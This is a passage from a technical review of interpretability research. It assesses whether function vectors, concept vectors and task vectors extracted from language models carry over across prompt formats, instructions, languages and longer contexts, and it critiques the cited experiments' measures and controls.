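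For the query "salty", Llama 70B without a vector gives 49% probability to the first token of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the experimenters added antonym vectors from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
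| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

Of the three function vectors, only the English one is of any use for producing the wanted answer, "sweet". The French function vector retains at most about 0.05 of the English vector's gain, because "sweet" is not among the five tokens that gained most from it, and the fifth of those gained three points. The multiple-choice function vector retains close to zero. The French concept vector retains 1.10 (54/49) of the English concept vector's gain, and the multiple-choice one retains 0.71 (35/49).

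The two failures are of different kinds. "Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so the French function vector did make the model produce an opposite, but in French. This is a failure if the goal is an English word, but the antonym relation carried over. In the multiple-choice case there is no sign of that relation. The example prompt in the paper's appendix already ends with an opening bracket, so the next token there is a letter. If the other extraction prompts end in the same way, the vector cannot simply have stored the token that follows them. It seems instead to make the model start a multiple-choice answer from the opening bracket.

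"Salty" is a single query chosen as an illustration, and the pattern across all the concepts and models is similar but less consistent. Function vectors from English open-ended prompts gave the largest gains. Those from other formats, especially multiple choice, often lost much of their effect, though they remained effective for some concepts in some models. Concept vectors gave smaller gains, but these more often stayed positive regardless of which prompts the vectors came from.

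The pull towards French also appears in the averages for the two large models, but it was negligible in the two small ones. In the large models, function vectors from French prompts made French translations considerably more likely, while concept vectors from the same prompts did not. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much as those from French prompts, which Opiełka and colleagues take as a sign of a general foreign-language signal. The ambiguous prompts already contain French answers, so a general push away from English would naturally favour French.

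A further test reversed the languages, using prompts that contained Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo", rather than an English word. Both kinds of vector had weaker effects than in the original test, but the result still suggests that a concept vector supplies the relation and the prompt determines the language.

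### The price of steadiness

Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency directly, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after adding an English open-ended vector with those after adding a French or multiple-choice one. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Concept vectors had lower divergences in all four models. But weak vectors tend to score well on this measure, because two vectors that barely change the model's output produce nearly the same output. The gains in the "salty" example are better evidence, since concept vectors there are both consistent and strong.

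The choice of settings also favours portability. For each model, the experimenters picked the number of heads and the injection strength that gave the largest average effect across all formats on antonym prompts. They used one to five heads and a strength of 10 or 15. In Llama 8B, the "function vector" is a single head's output multiplied by ten, whereas Todd and colleagues added the sum of ten heads' outputs to GPT-J.

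An earlier version of the work, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), shows how much such details may matter. It used function vectors at their normal size, built from 20 heads in Llama 8B and 100 in Llama 70B, and concept vectors at ten times their normal size, built from three heads. In an ambiguous antonym test, concept vectors from French worked as well as those from English, but multiple-choice vectors of either kind did almost nothing. The later success of multiple-choice concept vectors may therefore depend on settings tuned with all the formats taken into account, although the ambiguous prompts also differed between the two versions.

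A more serious limitation of concept vectors is that they hardly work on zero-shot prompts. In the 2025 version, function vectors reached about 50% in Llama 8B and 58% in Llama 70B, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. The later paper again found a minimal zero-shot effect. Its explanation is that concept vectors can only strengthen a task the prompt already contains, while function vectors can start one it doesn't. Ambiguous prompts do contain the task, because they include antonym demonstrations.

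Concept vectors lose much of their practical appeal because they still need some demonstrations in the prompt, which people usually extract a vector to avoid. They could still help steer a model towards one of several tasks already in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues present concept vectors and function vectors as evidence that models represent a relation in one place and act on it largely through another. They do not propose concept vectors as a replacement for function vectors.

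Not every task has a concept vector. In the 2025 version, the best head for representing "next" and "previous" consistently across lists such as weekdays and more abstract puzzles with letters or words in a row scored 0.16, against 0.75 for the best head on verbal concepts such as antonyms. Llama 70B still gave the next or previous item in familiar lists with 98% accuracy. A model can evidently do a task well in several formats without a single head that represents it consistently across them, or at least without one that a linear measure can find.

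### Patching from one format into another

Function vectors depend heavily on format, so the heads behind them might matter only within one format. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama 70B by taking head activations from intact prompts in one format and patching them into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the largest average rise in the probability of the right answer from patching any single head, and how many of the five most influential heads were among the five that make up the function vector.

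| Activations from | Patched into | Largest effect of one head | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

One function-vector head, in layer 31, is among the top five heads for all six pairs, while no concept-vector head is in the top five for any pair. The function-vector heads therefore still have a causal effect when the format changes, at least when the target is an open-ended prompt. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice targets, where effects of 0.01 or 0.02 are so small that the ranking of heads could be mostly noise.

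The second row is hard to reconcile with the "salty" result. Patching in activations from multiple-choice prompts helps restore the right answer in an open-ended English prompt, yet steering with a vector made from such activations produced an opening bracket. A plausible reason is that the steering was much stronger. Patching replaces one head's output with another of ordinary size, so the rest of the model can still determine the answer's format. Steering in Llama 70B adds five heads' outputs at ten times their size, which magnifies any format information they carry along with the relation. Repeating the steering at a strength of one would test this explanation.

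### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also describe the task in words instead of giving examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends the function-vector method to such prompts and compares the resulting vectors with ordinary function vectors from examples on about 50 tasks. It mainly tests the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

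The recipe relies on comparing good prompts with spoiled ones, and an instruction has no labels to shuffle. They solved this as follows.

1. Show the examples to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and have it write many possible instructions, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning". Keep the five that work best.
2. Make spoiled prompts by replacing the instruction with uninformative text that is about as probable under the model. This is either a string of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.
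3. Rank the heads and sum their average outputs as for an ordinary function vector, here with the top 20.

These instruction vectors, added a third of the way through the model's layers, raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves gave between 71% and 85% accuracy in the four main models. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base ones.

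Vectors made from instructions and vectors made from demonstrations come from mostly different attention heads. Each vector is built from 20 heads, and the two kinds share seven of them in the two 3-billion-parameter models and four in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the two mechanisms partly overlap.

Davidson and colleagues then swapped the settings, trying demonstration vectors on zero-shot prompts and instruction vectors on prompts with ten shuffled-label demonstrations. Both did worse than in their original settings, and the performance of instruction vectors dropped more.

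This is weaker evidence of dependence on form than it seems. Part of the loss occurs because zero-shot prompts are harder for demonstration vectors anyway, as they were in GPT-J. Instruction vectors are instead at a disadvantage on shuffled-label prompts, which contain ten misleading pairs. Of the two, only demonstration vectors are built from heads selected for restoring correct answers on such prompts. Neither setting contains an instruction, so the experiment never tests a demonstration vector in an instruction prompt.

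Adding both vectors at once worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models, as expected if the two carry different information about the task. The exception was the base Llama 8B, for which the chosen layer was a poor one. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention larger, so the experimenters ran a control in which they added the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this worked about as well as adding one of each. The doubled vector did worse than the pair more often when the experimenters chose the best layers or tested the vectors in the opposite settings.

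So some of the benefit comes from the strength of the intervention, and Davidson and colleagues leave open how much. The control also does not match the interventions in size. Adding two orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a vector about 1.4 times as long as each, whereas doubling a vector makes it twice as long. Scaling both interventions to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

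Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt (instructions or demonstrations) to choose the heads and the other to compute the heads' average outputs. All of these did worse than the matched vectors. In most cases, performance dropped less with instruction heads and demonstration outputs than with the reverse. They conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and that demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

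The paper's figures for individual heads allow another reading. In the demonstration setting, instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the average effect of the heads chosen for that setting, depending on the model. In the instruction setting, demonstration heads have 28% to 50% of the average effect of the heads chosen there. By this measure, demonstration heads carry over better. The effects of demonstrations are larger to begin with, which could explain why vectors built from demonstration outputs do better whichever heads they use.

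### Heads that name the task

As with multiple choice, a different way of choosing heads finds ones that are more stable across forms of the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it most favours. On antonym prompts, some heads favour "opposite" and "reverse", which name the task rather than its answer. The researchers call these lexical task heads. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of them across 17 tasks are the same whether the task is posed through instructions or demonstrations. Few are among the top 20 function-vector heads.

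They also tested whether the heads' outputs carry over between prompt styles. They averaged the outputs on prompts of one style, scaled them up, and patched them into a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while outputs from a related task did not. This wrong-task control makes the experiment a real test of portability, but the heads recovered anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The criterion for including a head is also loose, since it requires only that one of the head's top ten tokens be on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts.

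Lexical task heads and concept vectors both carry over between task forms better than function vectors do, but it isn't clear that they are the same thing. Lexical task heads can start a task on a bare query, which concept vectors mostly cannot do. This difference may be partly due to method, since Yang and Li's team overwrote many heads across several layers, while Opiełka and colleagues added one vector at one layer.

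*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a single layer misses part of what an instruction does. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of an instruction into a prompt containing only the query. In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, copying two layers together helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each alone. If instructions generally work this way, a vector added at one layer captures only part of the model's representation of the task, so its failure in a new form doesn't prove that the two forms have nothing in common.

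### What a change of template leaves alone

These results differ from those on rewording, where Nadaf's antonym vectors, for example, lost nothing between templates in very different styles, because the reworded prompts still call for the same kind of answer. "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" both require the same English word as the next token. If a vector combines the relation with an instruction to answer in a single English word, both parts suit either template, so the vector appears to be independent of form. The answer instruction is different in a French or multiple-choice prompt, so a vector taken from one brings the wrong kind of answer with it, as happened with "salty".

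Good transfer between templates is therefore poor evidence that a function vector represents an abstract relation. Cheng and Zhang's small study also supports this, because patching failed between "5" and "five" but almost always worked between two sets of one-word sentiment labels.

Opiełka and colleagues tested this account by rewriting the multiple-choice prompts so that the options had no letters and the model had to answer with the word itself. The next token was then an ordinary English word, as in an open-ended prompt, but the function vectors still clustered by format. So the type of token cannot be the whole explanation. The formats also differ in that the model picks a multiple-choice answer from a list in the prompt instead of finding it unaided. The 2025 version had already found that many function-vector heads are sensitive to this distinction.

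The "kind of answer" that a template preserves may thus include how the model arrives at it. But the check compares only the vectors' directions, and the patching results show that nearly orthogonal activations can still have an effect. A better test would be to add a vector from the letterless questions to the "salty" prompt. If "sweet" became much more likely, the letters and brackets would have caused the earlier failure. If the model instead repeated a word from the prompt, the vector would encode the procedure for choosing from a list.

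## Does a vector carry over from one language to another?

Changing the language of a task can mean changing the input language or the output language. In the first case, a vector comes from English sentences labelled "fear" or "joy", and the model has to label a German sentence with the same English words. In the second, a vector comes from English words paired with French translations, and the model has to give the German translation instead. A vector with no information about language should pass the first test but would fail the second unless something in the prompt showed which language to answer in.

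Papers tend to call both of these cross-lingual transfer. The "salty" prompts showed that vectors extracted from French examples pulled the model towards French. That was a problem with the output language, and we can't infer from it whether those vectors work on French input.

### A new input language

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether a vector carries over when the input language changes. Qwen3-8B and the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B are given a sentence in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and asked to label it with any emotions it expresses, from a short list such as anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

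For each language, the experimenters built a function vector from prompts with five demonstrations in that language. They chose the attention heads only once, using a simpler task in which the answer appears in the prompt, and kept 20 heads for Qwen and five for Llama. While the model processed a zero-shot prompt, they added the vector at the layers that contain those heads, because adding it at a single layer had given little improvement.

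The table gives macro F1 scores for Qwen3-8B. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100, penalises both missed and false labels, and gives every emotion equal weight. Each score obtained with a vector is an average over five random seeds.

| Vector from | English input | German input | Chinese input | Spanish input | Russian input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
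| German | 50.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Spanish | 54.4 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

On German sentences, the German vector raises the score from 16.9 to 41.9, and the English vector raises it to 44.1. The retained gain of the English vector is therefore

$$\frac{44.1-16.9}{41.9-16.9}=\frac{27.2}{25.0}\approx 1.09$$

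This denominator is the better kind because it comes from a vector made for the new setting. But the English vector's small advantage may not mean much. When Xue and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations between five and nine, the English vector scored 43.7 on German sentences and the German one 43.3, a retained gain of 1.02. Over all 20 combinations of different languages in the table, the retained gain ranges from 0.82 to 1.09, with a mean of about 0.95, so on average these vectors lose very little of their gain when the input language changes.

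Llama's results are less even. On Russian sentences, the score rises from 21.9 to 53.3 with the Russian vector but only to 42.4 with the English one, a retained gain of 0.65. The English vector seems to have been fairly weak in general, like the weak source templates in Nadaf's study. It was also the worst of the five on English sentences (39.6, compared with 43.0 for the Russian vector), and it was worst or second worst for every input language except Chinese, where it was joint best. The distance between English and Russian is therefore probably not the reason for its lower score on Russian sentences.

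### What stayed in English

In the German prompts that Xue and colleagues print in their appendix, only the sentence to be labelled is in German. The instruction, the list of emotions and the closing marker "###Answer:" are in English, and the model has to answer in English too, with "fear" rather than "Angst". The experiment therefore tests a new input language but not a new output language.

This makes the good results less surprising. The kind of answer is the same in every cell of the table, as it was when Nadaf reworded prompts. The last few tokens before the answer are the same English text too, whatever the language of the sentence. English answers may also be an easy case because models trained mostly on English text tend to produce English by default.

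The shared text may also help explain why the vectors are so alike. Between any two languages, their cosine similarity is 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. Xue and colleagues take this as support for a shared representation of the task. But the vectors are averages over the same heads, taken at the end of prompts with the same English wording, so some of the similarity would appear for any task. Comparing them with a vector for a different labelling task in the same template would show how much.

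The scoring also allows a simpler explanation. On zero-shot prompts, Xue and colleagues counted only the first token the model generated, so an answer that began "The man" got no credit, even if it would have named the right emotion later. A vector that merely made the model start with an emotion word would raise the score in every language, because the model could work out the right emotion from the sentence without the vector's help.

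Xue and colleagues tested part of this with a second set of prompts. They removed the instruction and added two irrelevant lists, one of colours and one of nations, above the list of emotions. Without a vector, Qwen scored between 0.0 and 8.0 in the five languages, and it answered "yellow" for the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No.'" With vectors, it scored between 35.6 and 64.6 and answered "fear" for the same sentence. The retained gain was again high, at 0.89 to 1.10.

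The vectors therefore make the model choose from the right list as well as answer immediately. This means they do specify the task, but only modestly, because the list of emotions is still in the prompt. That specification hardly needs to involve the language of the input.

### Vectors added to real demonstrations

Xue and colleagues also added vectors to prompts that already had five demonstrations. Comparing their two tables for Qwen shows that scores rose in 21 of 25 combinations and fell by less than two points in the other four, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. The median change was a rise of 1.6 points. The largest rise by far was for German sentences after English demonstrations, where the score went from 45.2 to 59.1.

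These results can't show how well a vector carries over from one language to another, because the vector and the demonstrations always came from the same language. Using English for both with a German query, for example, doesn't test what an English vector would add to German demonstrations, or a German vector to English ones.

The same tables do contain a useful comparison between vectors and the demonstrations behind them. On German sentences, real demonstrations gave 64.1 when they were in German and only 45.2 when they were in English. The corresponding vectors, on zero-shot prompts, gave 41.9 and 44.1. Taking a vector seems to remove most of the penalty for using the wrong language, but it also removes much of the benefit of using the right one. One possible reason is that German demonstrations show how German annotators applied the labels, for example how many they gave to each sentence.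 The zero-shot test could not detect that, since its first-token scoring allows for only one label. (With demonstrations in the prompt, the model could generate up to ten tokens.)

### A new output language

Translation is a natural test of the output side because the answer must be in a particular language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from English words paired with their French, German or Spanish translations, one vector per language. They used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Cohere's multilingual model Tiny Aya. They then added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 new English words and looked for the correct translations into ten languages. Seven of the ten (Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi) were not used to build any of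 the vectors.

Their measure is the rank of the right answer among all possible next tokens, where the most probable one has rank 1. For each word and language, they calculated

$$\Delta\text{rank} = \text{rank without the vector} - \text{rank with the vector}$$

for the first token of the correct translation. A positive value means that the vector moved the translation closer to the top. The average was positive for all ten languages, with the largest gains when the experimenters added the vector in the middle layers. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese improved most, but their translations had also started from much lower ranks.

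Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 has a large gain but is still nowhere near being the model's answer. A few very low-ranked words can also dominate the average gain. If one of the 120 words rose by 60,000 places and the others did not move, the mean gain would be 500 places, though at most one translation could have become correct. The paper does not report how often the correct translation ranked first, so one can't calculate a retained gain in accuracy from it.

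The tokens that gained the most probability are good evidence that the vector is not simply promoting foreign words at random, which the rank results alone would not rule out. For "password" in Gemma, the Italian "parola" gained 11 percentage points, the Spanish "contraseña" three, and the Russian word less than one. For "spoon", the top tokens were "spoon" and "Spoon", followed by Russian, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish words for spoon. The vector seems to promote words that mean the same as the query in any language, including the original English.

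Making a German word more likely is not enough to get a German translation if the vector raises an Italian word more, because the model can produce only one next token. "Parola" came first for "password" although no vector came from Italian demonstrations. When a vector promotes translations into many languages at once, something else, such as the prompt or a second vector, has to select the language.

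### Shared heads and a removed direction

Laiyk and colleagues also found that the ten most influential heads are largely the same for different target languages, which they offer as evidence for a translation signal that does not depend on the language. All translation directions share eight of the ten heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

This overlap is much greater than chance, but it may have little to do with translation. Todd and colleagues used one list of heads for all their tasks, from antonyms to capital cities, and Xue and colleagues labelled emotions with heads chosen on an unrelated task. If most tasks rely on many of the same heads, two translation tasks will too. Comparing the translation lists with one for antonyms, in the same models, would show whether translation directions share more heads with each other than with an unrelated task.

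The second result comes from removing the vector's direction instead of adding it. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the same direction as the function vector, the experimenters replaced each state $h$ with

$$h - \alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along that direction. Correct translations then ranked lower, both in the language the vector was taken from and in others. Accuracy on 11 general benchmarks, including tests of common sense and of school and university subjects, hardly changed. The paper reports a largest change of one to two points, but its table shows a three-point drop for Gemma (from 0.73 to 0.70) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

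So the model uses this direction when it translates, and in more than one language. It is harder to tell how specific the direction is to translation. Removing any one direction out of a few thousand might leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, and the benchmarks mostly require choosing between given answers. A better comparison would be to remove the direction for another word task, such as antonyms, and see whether translation suffers as much.

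### Separating the language from the meaning

Laiyk and colleagues' vectors seem to carry the instruction to translate without the target language. Earlier, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used activation patching on single words to track a concept separately from the language in which the model expresses it. For whole sentences, the clearest evidence of a separation comes from *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026), which corrupted translation prompts in two ways.

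1. In the first kind of spoiled prompt, every demonstration is a correct translation, but the translations are in a mixture of wrong languages. The prompt still shows that the task is to translate but no longer shows into which language. Heads that restore the right answer here are language heads.
2. In the second kind, every answer is in the right language but is a random sentence, unrelated to the input. The prompt shows the language but not that the answer should mean the same as the input. Heads that restore the right answer here are translation heads.

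The experiments covered 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. In Gemma-3-12B, of the heads that are in the top 5% of language heads or the top 5% of translation heads, 13% are in both groups (a Jaccard index of 0.13), so the model mostly uses different heads for the two tasks.

The second kind of spoiling closely resembles the shuffled-label prompts used to make ordinary function vectors. When Laiyk and colleagues shuffled French words among the demonstrations, the answers were still all French. A head that carried only the information "answer in French" would have had nothing to restore, so it would have ranked too low to be chosen. This probably explains why their vectors promote translations into so many languages. The chosen heads still carry some information about language, as the pull towards French in larger models shows.

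Lasnier and colleagues then steered with both sets of heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts with demonstrations, then added that average at the head's own layer while the model translated from a prompt containing only the sentence and the labels "Q:" and "A:". Steering 1% of the heads from each set was enough for Gemma-3-12B to match or beat its own performance with a written instruction to translate.

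For translation out of English, the average BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference translation, was 34.9. The paper compares this with 37.5 for five real demonstrations. The comparison is inexact because the table labels 37.5 as an average over all 20 directions, including 10 into English, which are usually easier.

With only one of the two sets of heads, the model sometimes uses the wrong language or fails to translate. In the paper's five English-to-French examples, the model translated every sentence with translation heads alone, but wrote two of the translations in Chinese and one in Spanish. With language heads alone, it always wrote in French, but its whole output for two of the sentences was "Vrai" ("true"). It translated the other three properly, so the two sets do not completely separate translation from language choice.

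### Swapping the two parts

In the most direct test of portability, Lasnier and colleagues kept the language vectors for one translation direction and took the translation vectors from each of the others. Translation quality stayed about the same whichever direction the translation vectors came from, except when Wolof was involved. The translation vectors, which represent "give a sentence with the same meaning", therefore carry over across output languages, while the language vectors, which represent instructions such as "in French", stay tied to their language.

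The cosine similarities between the vectors fit this result. Outputs of the top translation head have similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 between most translation directions, and close to 0 with the head's average output on ordinary web text. The similarities between emotion vectors lack this kind of comparison. Outputs of the top language head are similar mainly when the target language is the same, with a few exceptions for related languages or scripts, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

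A user could therefore reuse the translation part for a new language but would still need a language part made from examples in that language. Every translation direction tested has English on one side, so it is not known whether the same parts would work for a pair such as Hindi to Arabic.

Scoring the two parts separately also matters, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a function vector to Llama 2 7B while it translated sentences from Chinese to English. Outputs in the wrong language became 73% less common, but BLEU fell by 37%.

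Vectors that represent a language do not carry over well to other languages. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) subtracted a model's average activations on English text from those on the same text in another language. They added the difference to English demonstrations to help the model answer questions in that language. On school mathematics problems in 12 languages, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.0% without a vector and 65.9% with the vector for the question's language. Vectors from the closest other language gave 63.6%, or 53% of the gain, and those from the most distant language gave 62.1%, or 22% of the gain.

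Random vectors of the same length gave 62.4%, a retained gain of 0.29. A small positive retained gain is therefore not proof that anything has carried over, at least when the right vector adds only five points. The gains in Xue and colleagues' experiments are mostly much larger, but their paper does not include a random vector for comparison.

### Languages that the model knows less well

Wolof was the exception in Lasnier and colleagues' swaps, and vectors for translation directions that involve it were less similar to the rest, by about 0.3. In the Qwen3 models, which write Swahili poorly, hardly any heads stood out for translation into Swahili. Moving the vector may not be the problem in these cases. If a model can barely write a language, a vector made for that language will fail too, and the denominator of the retained gain will be close to zero.

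Xue and colleagues tested only widely used languages, as did Laiyk and colleagues. The other evidence on languages with little training text comes from vectors built without demonstrations, so it applies only indirectly.

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, made vectors from lists of positive and negative words and used them to change the tone of generated text. An output counted as a success only if it had the right tone and was in the language of the prompt. With a vector from English words, Gemma-3-4B succeeded 95.0% of the time in English, 54.6% in Hausa, 37.8% in Javanese and 25.6% in Sundanese. Qwen3-4B succeeded only 1.8% of the time in Hausa.

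A vector built from word lists in 11 languages, including these three, did only slightly better in Gemma, at 58.9% for Hausa, 37.9% for Javanese and 27.2% for Sundanese. So the English origin of the first vector explains little of the shortfall. The experimenters describe one way a moved vector can do harm, which they call linguistic collapse. In Gemma, activations on Javanese text are much shorter than those on English text. A vector of fixed length that works in English can therefore overwhelm them, and at high strengths the output became incoherent. Laiyk and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their vectors to the length of the activation at the point of injection.

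A language that is a weak target for steering can still be a good source of steering vectors. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activations on literal sentences from its average activations on metaphors, idioms, irony or sarcasm in the same language. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it continued a plain caption in another language. Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, the share of outputs with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. Because both sets of sentences are in the same language, the subtraction should remove much of what identifies that language, so the prompt can determine the language of the output.

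For Qwen3-8B, the results depended heavily on the target language.

| Target language | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from other languages | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.2% | 1.56 |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% | Below 0 |

The Bengali ratio is unreliable because Bengali's own vector raised the rate by less than two points. But vectors from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, compared with only 6.7 for vectors from German. Bengali examples evidently yield a good vector, even though any vector has little effect when the model writes Bengali. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found a similar pattern with real demonstrations in the prompt. Strong target languages tended to be weak sources, and the best sources were languages with fewer resources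 and non-Latin scripts.

The model's own ability seems to set much of the limit on how well steering works. When Liu and colleagues asked directly for the figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it 20.8% of the time and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B 61.1%. Ministral also responded better to steering in Bengali. Its rate rose from 8.3% to 20.6% with the Bengali vectors and to 13.3% with vectors from other languages, which therefore retained 0.41 of the gain.

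## Does a vector hold up in longer contexts and longer answers?

Most of the results so far come from prompts of a few lines and answers of one word. An experimenter can lengthen the prompts by extracting a vector from 32 demonstrations instead of five, or by putting pages of unrelated text before the query when applying the vector. The answer can also run to hundreds of words or have separate parts, such as an antonym followed by the name of a company. A vector might work under one of these changes and fail under another, and researchers have tested some of them far more than others.

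### More demonstrations behind the vector

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from base Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They followed Hendel and colleagues' method but used the colon just before the answer instead of the arrow. They chose the layer for each task using eight demonstrations, then varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32.

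On 12 of 14 short tasks, vectors from more demonstrations worked better, and their gains were roughly in line with the model's own. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Gemma got better at both with more demonstrations, but even vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not restore. In Qwen3 models, vectors fell short in this way on four tasks, including English-to-French translation.

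Xiong and colleagues saw smaller benefits. In Llama-3.1-8B, task vectors for capitalising or reversing a list of letters improved only slightly with more demonstrations. Their task operator got worse on some tasks when one prompt held too many demonstrations. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight solved this, and accuracy at deleting repeated letters rose from 28.1% with eight demonstrations to 46.1% with 64. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) also averages activations over many runs, which lets a vector draw on more examples than the model's context window can hold. Averaging adds demonstrations without lengthening each prompt, so it doesn't test how a vector behaves in a longer one.

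### The token just before the answer

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other template tokens: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They copied each state to the matching token of a zero-shot prompt. Accuracy stayed near zero for most tasks, yet a simple linear classifier could identify the demonstrated task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but for most tasks only the state just before an answer can make the model do the task.

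Function vectors behaved the same way in Qwen3, but the team could not get them to work on zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3. They suspect that the vector needs to be stronger in Gemma 3 because of the model's normalisation and the growing size of its residual stream. That would explain why task vectors worked in the same models, since a task vector replaces the existing state with one of the right size. If so, the failure is weak evidence about portability, because these vectors failed in the setting they came from.

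The importance of the final token also helps explain why Cheng and Zhang could not change the task by overwriting a single position, since they did not test the token just before the answer. They did test the last token of the demonstrations, but that token's state wasn't necessary, because the model still answered every question correctly when they replaced it with zeros.

Replacing many states together worked for some pairs of tasks. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the states at all of the roughly 19 tokens in the demonstrated outputs, the model switched to the other task 90% of the time, averaged over three favourable pairs. The rate was 10% when they replaced the states at a random ten of those tokens, and 1% with seven. They conclude that steering requires coordinated changes at many positions. But task vectors work from a single position, the one just before the answer. Cheng and Zhang's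 partial replacements also left much of the evidence for the competing task available to the model.

The same study always used sentiment judgment as the task but varied the labels. The experimenters replaced the states at all the demonstration tokens and ran 20 trials for each combination.

| Labels behind the new states | Labels in the prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | good / bad | 100% |
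| good / bad | positive / negative | 95% |
| positive / negative | + / − | 55% |
| + / − | positive / negative | 25% |

Cheng and Zhang interpret the first two rows as evidence of an abstract sentiment task, separate from the particular label words. Under their scoring rule, though, a trial counts as a transfer only if a model that reads "good" and "bad" in its prompt answers "positive" or "negative", so the states must also have carried the label words. The lower rates for symbols suggest that this transfer is less reliable when the kind of label changes, although 11 and 5 successes out of 20 give only rough estimates.

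### Adding a vector once or at every token

One of Li and colleagues' tasks is to give the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product. For "opponent, iDisk", the answer is "ally, Apple". If we inject a vector once, at the colon before the answer, the model can use the changed state directly to write "ally". By the time it reaches "Apple", the colon is several tokens back. The vector can still have an effect, because attention heads in the layers above the injection can read from the colon's position, but they may not. The text written since then also influences the output and can weaken the vector's effect.

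Adding the vector at every generated token removes the need to look back, but an antonym vector would then still be present after the comma, where it would push the model to find an opposite of "iDisk". The additions can also build up. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that each steered token influences later tokens, which then receive the vector as well. A steering strength that works for one word can therefore be too high for a paragraph.

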